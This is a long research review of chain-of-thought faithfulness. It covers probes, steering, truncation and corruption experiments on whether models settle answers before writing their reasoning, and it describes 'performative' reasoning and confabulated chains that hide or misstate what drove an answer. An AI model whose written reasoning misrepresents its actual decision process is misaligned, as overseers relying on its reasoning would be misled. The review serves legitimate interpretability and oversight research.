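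The comparison between resampled and inserted sentences isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers matched them by general meaning, but a sentence the model writes for a particular point in its chain can mention the people and risks involved, which may make it more persuasive. Resampling can also produce only what the model might plausibly write. That is enough to study doubts about blackmail, but a model that almost never writes 111 + 400 = 611 by itself would give researchers very few such errors to study.

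## Is the answer settled before the chain is written, and does the chain still count?

The experiments so far interfered with a chain already under way. On the post hoc reading, the model has its answer before it writes the first word. Researchers can test this without altering anything, by examining the network's activity just before the chain starts.

### Reading the answer early

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's internal activity. To build one for answers, the researcher records the activity at a fixed point in many runs, labels each recording with the answer the network went on to give, and checks whether the probe predicts the answers in new runs. If it does, the activity contains information about the answer, but the network may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability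 research, points out that the information could be left over from earlier processing.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, present the strongest direct evidence that models settle on answers early. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a man at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone), whether a statement about the order of three objects was right, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

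Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activity at the colon, the last token before the chain. From 500 training questions they computed the average activity before a final "yes" and before a final "no", and used the difference as the probe:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activity on a new question points in the direction $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

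The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. It was about 0.99 or higher for every model on anachronisms and social questions, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues expected the lower figures because a chain improves accuracy on logical deduction and the models probably work out much of the answer while writing it. But a chain improved accuracy on sports questions by nearly as much on average, and the AUC there was 0.81 to 0.96. So an answer can be fairly readable before the chain is written, even on a task where the chain helps.

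The probe may also be detecting something less than an answer. Cox and colleagues think it picks up general concepts, such as implausibility, from which the answer follows. Suppose that by the colon the network already represents that an iPhone doesn't belong in 1945. That representation will predict the answer whether the model later answers from it directly or writes it down and draws the conclusion from the text. The probe therefore doesn't show how the model reaches its answer, just as the twitch in Frankfurt's footnote predicts what Jones will decide but doesn't show how he decides it.

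### Pushing the answer

To find out whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activity while it runs. At every position $t$ after the prompt, they replaced the activity $x_t$ with

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer. As a control, they added random directions of the same size at right angles to $w$.

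Steering along $w$ changed more answers than the control, which steered along random directions, for every model and task. At high strengths, the control still changed about half of the answers, as we would expect if it reduced the model to guessing between two options. The gap between $w$ and the control was clearest in the two largest models, which random directions disturbed less.

The chains that the models wrote under steering are more informative than the number of changed answers. In one, the model called Lionel Messi a basketball player and so judged an implausible sentence about him plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the wrong answer follows from a false premise in the chain. In another, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were. They call this non-entailment, because the premises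 are true but the answer doesn't follow from them.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the chains. In a random sample of 200 that Cox and colleagues used to check the sorting, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as both, meaning that they had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those. Chains with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger. They make up more than half of the sample, and they look like the work of a model that could no longer reason properly.

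Confabulation suggests that changing the internal result alters what the model writes. Non-entailment suggests that the change can reach the answer without passing through the chain, and Cox and colleagues use it to argue that steering doesn't work only by changing the text. They acknowledge a gap in this argument, because they kept adding $w$ while the model wrote the answer, so steering may have acted directly on the choice of the last word. Strong steering also doesn't show how much the same direction contributes at its ordinary strength.

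By contrast, in gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than the control on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle most answers within the chain and depend more on its text, which fits what Kang and colleagues found when the same model did addition. On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer before the chain, but steering had little effect. Either the model didn't rely on the information the probe used, or the steering method was too crude to show that it did.

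### Removing the chain and contradicting it

Cox and colleagues also intervened on the text, using 50 questions for each model and task that the model had answered correctly. To remove the chain, they replaced it with three dots and the words "So the best answer is:". To contradict it, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's own chain so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models, except in the second column, which gives the average change in accuracy when a model writes a chain.

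| Task | Gain from chain (points) | AUC before the chain | Changed after removal (%) | Changed after contradiction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social questions | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | +9.4 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

Removing the chain changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 pairings. On the anachronism task, every model followed the chain more than half the time when it pointed to the other answer. This happened even though the task looks like an ideal case for the post hoc reading, because the answer is almost perfectly readable at the start, the chain barely improves accuracy, and the answer nearly always stays the same without it. If the chain had no influence, or if it and the answer only shared a common source, changing the chain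 to point to the other answer should have made no difference.

Cox and colleagues regard removal as the direct test of whether the answer came first. They conclude that the model forms its answer before the chain but holds it "defeasibly", so that contrary reasoning can override it. The alternative is a text route with an idle backup, where the answer $A$ is the chain's result $C$ whenever there is one, and otherwise the internal result $R$. On the account that Cox and colleagues give,

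$$A = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the chain supports a result other than } R \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two accounts predict the same answer for every combination of $C$ and $R$. Both predict $R$ if the chain is missing and $C$ if the chain conflicts with the internal result. When the chain and the internal result agree, as they usually do in an ordinary run, the accounts differ only about which one produced the answer. So editing the chain or changing the internal result can't decide between the accounts. The evidence would have to come from the steps in between, such as whether the final forward pass draws on the chain when it is intact.

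Both accounts imply that the chain wins every conflict, but between 22 and 48 percent of the anachronism answers stayed the same when GPT-5 edited the chain to contradict them. Some of those edits may have failed to imply the opposite answer, but the limes example also shows a steered model giving an answer that its own chain contradicted. We would expect all of these results if the chain and the internal result both add to the score of each option. The internal result is enough when the chain is missing, a contrary chain outweighs it on many questions, and steering can reverse that. I would call this the best fit to the data as a whole, except that averages over many questions could also hide a mixture, with the chain deciding some questions and the internal result deciding others.

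Two results in the table don't fit the idea that removing the chain tests whether the answer was formed in advance. Gemma 2 9B changed 52 percent of its sports answers when the chain was removed, although the AUC there was 0.96. When a different prompt asked for the answer alone, the same model got 77.8 percent of sports questions right, against 89 percent with a chain, so at most a quarter of its correct answers should have changed. The three dots probably confused the model, so the 52 percent figure overstates how much it needed the chain.

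On logical deduction, by contrast, probes found little sign of an answer before the chain in the two smaller Qwen models (AUCs of about 0.7), yet removing the chain changed none of their 50 answers. A simple probe at a single token may have missed an answer that was already there, or a bias towards one of the two options may have kept the answers the same. The models may also have started the backup computation only when the dots and the closing phrase prompted them for an answer.

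### A wrong last line

A contradiction can also come from within the chain. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) took correct solutions to GSM8K problems and changed only the last line, so that correct working ended in a wrong stated answer. The results varied widely between models.

| Model | Right from the question alone (%) | Right with the correct chain (%) | Right despite the wrong last line (%) | Gave the wrong stated answer (%) |
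| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6 | 97 | 28 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 1 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8 | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0 | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30 | 96 | 94 | 1 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because Garcia used two versions of the test. The 100 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B comes from the version with the more forceful last line. In calculating that figure, Garcia also ignored minus signs that the model added to its answers. In the milder version, the same model gave the stated wrong answer 59 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model in its family and 1 percent for the largest. The decline with size therefore holds within one family and one version of the test.

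Most of these models could solve almost none of the problems from the question alone, so the conflict was mainly between the working and the false last line. The 32-billion-parameter model got only 30 percent right without a chain but 94 percent right with a chain whose last line was false, so it must have taken most of those answers from the working. A researcher who recorded only that the corruption left its answers unchanged might have concluded that it ignored the chain.

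The line that states the answer also distorts tests of which part of a chain matters most. When Garcia corrupted the final third of the standard chains, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. With the answer line removed and the rest of the working kept, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the larger drop doesn't show that only the last steps matter. Corrupting the middle third now did the most harm, lowering accuracy by about 6 points. Since the model needed the chain but could do without almost any third of it, the remaining text must have been quite redundant.

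This problem affects designs that corrupt one part of a chain and keep the rest fixed. In the 2023 corruption test, the model wrote the rest of the chain itself, so the stated answer could change too. But the problem may help explain why Scalena and colleagues changed some answers by altering numbers after the decisive sentence, since some of those numbers were probably the answer itself. Cox and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the answer out of their misleading chains, so the models that followed those chains on anachronisms weren't just copying a last line.

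### Easy questions and hard ones

Cox and colleagues worked mainly with small models and short chains. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for early answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

They tracked each chain in three ways. A probe predicted the final answer from the model's activations so far, a forced answer showed what the model would choose if stopped at that point, and a second language model judged from the text whether the chain had reached a conclusion. A probe on a single token did little better than chance, so they trained one that combines activations from many tokens.

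On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader of the text could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative if the model keeps writing without revealing an answer it is already confident in. They measure this by the difference in how the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy change over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions.

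In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux runs, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90 percent confident from beginning to end. In one of these runs, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In another run, about a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. The model noted later in the chain that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

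In the second run, the early answer didn't last. Across many runs, Boppana and colleagues couldn't establish whether such changes usually begin inside the network or in the text. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations appeared in the chain twice as often after a shift in the probe as at other times. In GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come first. All of these patterns depended on the researchers' choice of time window and threshold.

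Other evidence from harder problems suggests that answers are not settled in advance. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5 3B after each step of its own solutions to GSM8K problems. Its answers were correct 2 percent of the time after the first step, 27 percent after the third and 56 percent at the end. Of the problems it eventually solved, it answered fewer than 4 percent correctly after the first step. Scalena and colleagues found that many chains pass through confident but temporary answers before the decisive sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, chains with such answers were more than twice as long as those without. Because they excluded questions that the model could answer without a chain, their study can't show how often answers are settled from the start. But it shows that an answer can become fixed halfway through a chain because of what came before, in which case only the second half could be post hoc.

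### Readable, available and used

A probe applied partway through a chain may also detect something other than the final answer. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activity must contain the information needed to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles whose chains consider several named candidates. At the token before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6 percent of the time. A second probe of the same design, trained to find the final answer, was right 22.1 percent of the time, little better than the 18.6 percent expected from guessing.

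That doesn't refute the results on easy questions. When Han, Kim and Jeon tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, their probes read the final answer far better than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe at once, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Their objection is also weaker against the probes of Cox and colleagues, which read the model's activity before the chain began and usually some way before any answer.

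Even if a probe correctly reads an answer from the model's activity, the model might not give that answer if asked. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared probe readings with the model's own answers in arithmetic. Probes could read information about the carries from the activity at the prompt, but the answer the model gave when stopped changed considerably over the chain and usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends checking early probe readings against the model's own preference, whether that preference lasts, and the effects of interventions.

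The easy questions in the study by Boppana and colleagues pass the first of these checks, since the forced answers were accurate early too. So the model had an answer available, not just information from which a probe could construct one. But a backup route would also give the model an answer if it were stopped early, and on an easy question that answer will usually match the final answer, whichever route produced the final one. These experiments make it very plausible that a direct route exists for such questions, but they don't show whether the model used it.

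### One source or two routes?

If the chain and the answer have a common source, we might expect the same activity with and without a chain. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* looked for this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For five models on four sets of questions, the paper compared the features active at the answer when the model responded directly with those active when it responded after its own chain.

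The two sets of features overlapped by 33 to 75 percent. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer in both conditions, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. Features that appeared in only one condition contributed little. This is good evidence that answering directly and answering after a chain depend on much of the same computation.

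The evidence for a common source is weaker, because such a source would have to act before the chain and help to shape it, and the researchers measured activity at the answer, after the chain was complete. In the Huhulian item, the model could activate the features that favour option D either by reading 7.2 percent in the text or by multiplying the two percentages internally. The two routes would then share their last stage without sharing an origin. The study also kept only questions on which the direct answer matched the answer after the chain, so we can't tell the routes apart by their results. If the routes do share parts, it is also harder to say whether the backup is a different mechanism at all, in Fischer and Ravizza's terms.

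The confabulated chains are more direct evidence on whether the chain and the answer share a source. When Cox and colleagues pushed the internal result towards "plausible", the model wrote a false premise to match, so the internal result can shape the text. It is less likely that the push altered the model's information about Messi and the model then reasoned correctly from the altered facts. To produce a false "plausible", the error would have to make the athlete and the action belong to the same sport, and a general disturbance would rarely do that.

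But for the internal result to be a common source, it must influence the chain, and the answer must not depend on the chain. The misleading chains show that on anachronisms the answer often does depend on the text. The internal result may therefore influence the answer partly through what the model writes. Cox and colleagues mention an experiment that could separate this path from a direct one, in which the steering stops just before the model states its answer. If the answer still matched the false premises, the effect could be coming through the text, although traces of the steering would remain in the activity at the earlier tokens.

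## Does the answer survive only where the model could do without the chain?

A backup can explain an unchanged answer only if it can produce that answer. If the direct route keeps answers the same, unchanged answers should be common on questions the model can answer without a chain and rare on questions it can't. A different pattern would count against the backup explanation, but this pattern would not favour it over the explanation that the chain has no influence, since both need a working direct route.

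The prediction can fail only if the test leaves part of the chain in the text or lets the model go on writing. If a researcher instead removes the whole chain and demands the answer at once, the model has to answer directly. An answer that was right with the chain then stays the same exactly when the model is also right without one, so the prediction is true by definition.

### Model size and difficulty

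Lanham and colleagues expected larger models to depend less on their chains, because a model that can already predict the answer confidently needs a chain less. They compared the answers that models of different sizes gave with the complete chain and with no chain. On six of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers more often than any other. They suspect that the smaller models couldn't yet use a chain well, since writing one hardly improved their accuracy.

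They then gave the models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Larger models matched their own answers more often on every kind of sum, and models of every size did so more often on easier sums. The models wrote out the total instead of choosing from a list, so few of these matches can have happened by chance.

Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when a faithful explanation matters. A weaker model would probably depend more on its chain, but that doesn't mean the stronger model's answers came from somewhere other than its chain. All these comparisons removed the whole chain, so the match rate was bound to rise as the models got better at answering without one.

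### Agreement and accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models. For Llama 2 on ARC (Easy), the match rate closely followed the model's accuracy without a chain. From the smallest model to the largest, that accuracy was 75, 84 and 92 percent, and the match rate was 76, 83 and 92 percent.

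At the other end of the scale, they found models that could not do the task but still gave the same answer with and without a chain. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, did so on 99.6 percent of AQuA questions, although its accuracy was only 25 percent. When the researchers listed the options in a different order in the two prompts, the match rate fell to 24 percent, because the model had been choosing a letter regardless of what it stood for. On TruthfulQA, where the right answer in the original data is always option A, the model scored 100 percent without a chain, and 26 percent after the researchers shuffled the options.

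To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues divide the match rate $M$ by a second quantity, $N$. This is the share of questions on which the model, answering without a chain, picks the same letter after the options have changed places:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{M}{N}$$

Three hypothetical models show the effect on questions with four options. A model that always picks A has $M = 1$ and $N = 1$, so it scores 1. A model that guesses at random has $M = 0.25$ and $N = 0.25$, so it scores 1 too. A model that is always right has $M = 1$, but its choice changes when the right answer moves to a new letter, which happens about three times in four, so $N = 0.25$ and it scores 4. The normalised score therefore measures agreement relative to the level we would expect from the model's preference for certain letters.

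Accuracy accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation in the uncorrected match rate across models and tasks, but 74 percent of the variation in the corrected score. Some of that increase comes from dividing by $N$, which is low for capable models and so raises their scores. But Bentham and colleagues also ran a version without the division, in which they listed the options in different orders with and without the chain, and accuracy still accounted for 86 percent of the variation.

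They conclude that the measure is a poor guide to faithfulness, since a model's chains would score as less faithful simply because the model was better at the task. They also suspect that capable models store much of a chain's content in their parameters and can use it without writing it down. To test this, they propose finding the parameters behind each step of a chain, altering them, and seeing whether the model can still answer. This could show whether the direct route relies on the same knowledge as the chain, but not which route produced the answer, because the model also needs that knowledge to write the step.

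Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with labels from human annotators and found that 69 percent of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted these labels at least as well as any of the automatic measures, with an AUC of 0.696. The match rate, by contrast, tends to suggest unfaithfulness most strongly on tasks where models are usually right. The annotators may have been too ready to distrust chains that ended in a mistake, so the disagreement doesn't show whether the human labels or the match rate is correct.

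### One altered step

The prediction gets a harder test when the model keeps part of its chain. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains that had led to right answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they introduced verbal errors, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. They placed the errors a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain.

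Their main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and a small DeepSeek reasoning model. They counted an error as carried through if the final answer was wrong.

| Model | Task | Accuracy with chain (%) | Errors carried through (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 |
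| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 40.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | MMLU | 52.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 16.8 |

In Gemma and Llama, errors did more damage on tasks where the model was less accurate. Jia and Mu describe this as a change from a decorative chain to a load-bearing one. The tasks also received different kinds of error, so Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations of task and error type in Gemma, with GSM8K as the easy task and multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard one.

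| Kind of error | Carried through on GSM8K (%) | Carried through on multistep arithmetic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement in words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

The kind of error evidently doesn't explain GSM8K's low figure, since false statements hardly raised it. In a statistical model of all the Gemma runs, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 percent. The kind of error matters more than that total suggests, because its effects partly cancel across tasks. It made a difference of 46 points on multistep arithmetic, but a small difference in the opposite direction on two other computational tasks. Jia and Mu also ranked multistep arithmetic as the hardest level, yet false statements did less than half as much damage there as on BIG-Bench Hard overall.

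Two people checked a sample of 500 continuations by hand. In one part of the sample, the software had marked 35 BIG-Bench Hard runs as errors carried through, but 14 of them had ended in the right answer. The software had misread them, often by picking up a stray letter A. In a random sample, the annotators found wrong answers in 6 of 25 runs on BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. The benchmarks fall in the same order, but samples this small can't establish the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

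Jia and Mu therefore put most weight on differences within MMLU, where every question has the same format. Gemma carried errors through in 7.5 percent of runs on high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93 percent, and in 52.2 percent on college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36 percent. Lucky guesses may explain part of this difference, because almost any change to the text could alter a guessed answer. If a model either knows the answer or guesses among four options, about six in ten of its right answers are guesses at 36 percent accuracy, compared with fewer than three in a hundred at 93 percent. MMLU runs with wrong answers reused 3.8 percent of the words found only in the altered step, compared with 1.9 percent in the other runs. Both shares are small, so this is weak evidence that the model had followed the error.

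### Two kinds of ability

Jia and Mu measure difficulty by accuracy with a chain, but the prediction about the direct route concerns accuracy without one. The two differ greatly on GSM8K, where most of the models Garcia tested could solve almost none of the problems from the question alone. Garcia didn't test Gemma-2-9B, but it is similar in size to those models, and it still reached the right answer in 96 percent of its altered runs. A complete answer already computed inside the network could explain few of these recoveries.

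The comparison with MMLU also contradicts the simple prediction. Models often answer MMLU questions well without a chain, as they did in 2023, so answers should survive more often there than on GSM8K, but Gemma's survived less often. Accuracy with a chain doesn't explain the results either. Llama was slightly less accurate on GSM8K than Gemma was on BIG-Bench Hard, yet it carried through less than a third as many errors. Something about GSM8K problems makes a damaged chain easy to repair, even for a model that often fails to solve them.

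DeepSeek breaks the pattern most clearly, with few errors carried through even on BIG-Bench Hard, where its accuracy was only 20 percent. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking learned in its training as a reasoning model. They also note that their method of generating text lowered its accuracy and that they kept only its longer solutions, so the table may not accurately reflect how difficult the questions were for it. I think where they put the error also matters. They altered the numbered steps that DeepSeek wrote after its thinking block, so if the thinking stayed in the context, the model could still use a complete, undamaged solution.

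### Silent bypass and self-correction

Jia and Mu divide the recoveries into silent bypass, where the model continues as if the error weren't there, and self-correction, where it identifies the error and fixes it. In their example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, but in the altered step she buys 7 and has 12. Continuing with "So she has 8 apples total" is silent bypass, while first pointing out that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, is self-correction.

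Many cases are less clear. In one, the altered step gave the value of "not(True)" as True, and Gemma then used the right value, False, without comment. It may have rejected the altered value or ignored it. A language model sorted the recoveries, and the share it labelled silent bypass depended heavily on its instructions, ranging from 4.0 to 89.2 percent across four versions. The two human annotators agreed on 97.4 percent of the sample, but they moved 86 of the 119 runs labelled self-correction to silent bypass. We can therefore trust the labels for right and wrong answers much more than any figure for how often a model ignored an error.

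The researchers also tried to control the behaviour by steering. A probe could predict from Gemma's activity around the altered step whether the answer would be wrong. But in 726 attempts, adding the probe's direction never caused a wrong answer in a run that had bypassed the error. Steering didn't make the model rely on the altered step, whereas the frozen attention patterns that Kang and colleagues used did.

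### What a recovery shows

When the model still gives the right answer after an error is inserted into its chain, Jia and Mu write, "the written CoT did not causally determine the output." They also say that making the model continue the chain, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, prevents it from working out the answer again from the question. But the question is still in the text. When the model objects that the problem says 3 apples, it has gone back to the question, and it has room to redo the rest. The original run contained no error to prompt this, so its answer could still have come from the chain.

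The chain may have determined the answer even in the altered run. Once the model has written "So total = 5 + 3 = 8", that sentence is part of the chain, and the final answer may depend on it. The result supports only the narrower claim that the altered step did not determine the answer in that run. Jia and Mu concede that a model with a high bypass rate might still write chains that accurately reflect its internal computation, but this concerns how well the chain describes the computation and does not change their causal claim about easy tasks.

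### Recovery without a ready answer

A small 2023 experiment had already separated the two kinds of ability. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (Gao, 2023) is mainly about dividing credit among the numbers in a chain, but the post begins with a corruption test on GSM8K. Gao picked a random number in a chain that had led to the right answer, replaced it with one at most 3 higher or lower, and had the model write the rest again.

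| Model | Accuracy with chain (%) | Still right after the change (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 68 |
| GPT-4 base model, with two worked examples | 73 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 33 |

Gao then looked only at problems that GPT-4 had solved with the chain but got wrong when it answered in a single forward pass. If GPT-4 had been falling back on an answer computed in one pass, few correct answers should have survived on these problems. GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 65 percent of the altered runs, almost the same as before. With 100 runs at most, the margin of error is at least nine points either way, but no plausible error would bring the figure near zero.

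This result rules out a single-pass answer as the usual backup here. It also counts against the view that GPT-4 had settled on the right answer before it wrote the chain, since its answer at that point was wrong. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) concludes more broadly, from Gao's experiment and the tests by Lanham and colleagues, that a model's final answer doesn't always align with its written reasoning. Gao is more cautious, writing that the mechanism is unknown and that the results aren't strong evidence of anything suspicious.

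GPT-4 could have recovered by recalculating in the new text, since it had as much room as it needed and had already solved these problems in writing. But room to write can't be the only factor, because early errors leave the most room and were still harder to recover from. In Jia and Mu's runs, 33.5 percent of errors a quarter of the way through the chain led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5 percent of those three quarters through. The correct steps before an error probably help the model repair it, although the chains also differed in length and difficulty.

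A commenter on Gao's post proposed another mechanism, in which the model treats the wrong number as a typo and continues with the number it expected. One chain in the post contains the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. If the first step were changed to 23 − 20 = 4, the model could still write 3 + 6 = 9 next, because a single subtraction is easy to do internally. It would still be following the rest of the chain, including the plan to subtract first and then add. The backup computation would then cover only one step, not the whole answer, and the model could have one for every step of a problem that it couldn't solve in one pass.

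Another commenter argued that how we interpret a recovery should depend on how much computation the model needs to restore the number. Copying a number from the question again takes almost none, so when a model ignores an error in a copied number, we learn little about whether the chain contributed to the answer. Gao chose at random which numbers to change, so the 65 percent figure combines errors in copied numbers with errors in calculated results.

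The revised prediction should therefore be that an answer survives an alteration when the model can restore the damaged step from the remaining text, whether or not it could answer the question unaided. This fits the high survival rates on GSM8K, where each step is usually much easier than the whole problem. We would need to measure how well Gemma can redo single steps to know whether this also explains the damage on multistep arithmetic.

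Being able to restore a step isn't always enough, because the model also has to treat the step as wrong. When Kang and colleagues put the same wrong sum in two places, gpt-oss-20b followed it every time, although it could surely have added 111 and 400. The size of the error seems to have little effect on whether a model rejects it, since Gemma carried errors through about as often when Jia and Mu raised a number by 1 as when they doubled it.

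### What models can answer without a chain in 2026

Models have become much better at answering without a chain since these experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all GSM8K-style grade-school word problems without writing anything first. Few of them would now qualify for Gao's comparison, which needs problems that the model can't solve in one pass.

Questions that link several facts show more clearly the limit of what a model can answer without a chain. In an informal test, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and told GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to give the answer as their first token. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning in any run. Belgrade's international airport is named after an inventor, and one question is which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the inventor's surname. In other versions, the model must first identify the city.

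| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra right (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five such steps when some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Each question had only 20 to 50 runs, and the examples in the table are among those Subramani found most instructive. Astra failed all 20 attempts to decode a short cipher, and it often fails on linked questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

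These figures can stand in for $p$, the chance that the direct route alone gives the original answer. Suppose each model uses a chain to correctly answer the version that names Belgrade, and its answer stays the same after a researcher removes the chain. For Sol, $p$ is about 0.3, so the unchanged answer is about 3.3 times as likely if the chain had no influence as if the direct route was an idle backup. For Astra, $p$ is about 1, so the same result favours neither explanation. On the version that begins with Einstein, Astra's $p$ is about 0.2 and the ratio is about 5. An experimenter therefore has to measure each model's unaided accuracy again, on the same questions as the truncation test.

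Subramani suspects that Astra's improvement comes from looping, a design in which a network passes its activity through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. In an ordinary network, if a fact emerges in a late layer, the early layers can't use it to look up another fact, because they have already run. With looping, they would run again with the first fact available. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, and Raschka, in an article on Astra and looped networks, questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought. If Subramani is right, some models can perform more sequential steps in a single forward pass than others of similar depth, and requiring the answer in one token restricts the direct route less than it did in 2023.

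## Can a test be built that a backup route does not defeat?

Truncation and corruption tests change the chain of thought but leave the question intact, so any route that starts from the question can still supply the answer. Newer tests change several things at once, divide credit among several causes, or alter the model's weights. They detect some backup routes that the 2023 tests miss, but none can show on its own which route a model took in an unaltered run.

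### Altering a step and its context

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter each step of a chain twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. They treat each sentence as a step and shift its numbers up or down by at most 3, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers. Then they stop the chain at that step, add "The final result is", and measure the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives after the complete chain.

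Let $P(c, x)$ be that probability, where $c$ is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and $x$ is 1 or 0 in the same way for the step itself. The True-Thinking Score is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\bigl|P(1,1) - P(1,0)\bigr| + \bigl|P(0,1) - P(0,0)\bigr|\Bigr).$$

The first difference is an ordinary corruption test on one step. The second difference helps with backups inside the chain. Suppose a chain states the final sum twice. Altering only the second statement may change nothing, because the model can still read the first statement. If the first statement is wrong too, the answer may depend entirely on the second, which then scores about 0.5 instead of 0.

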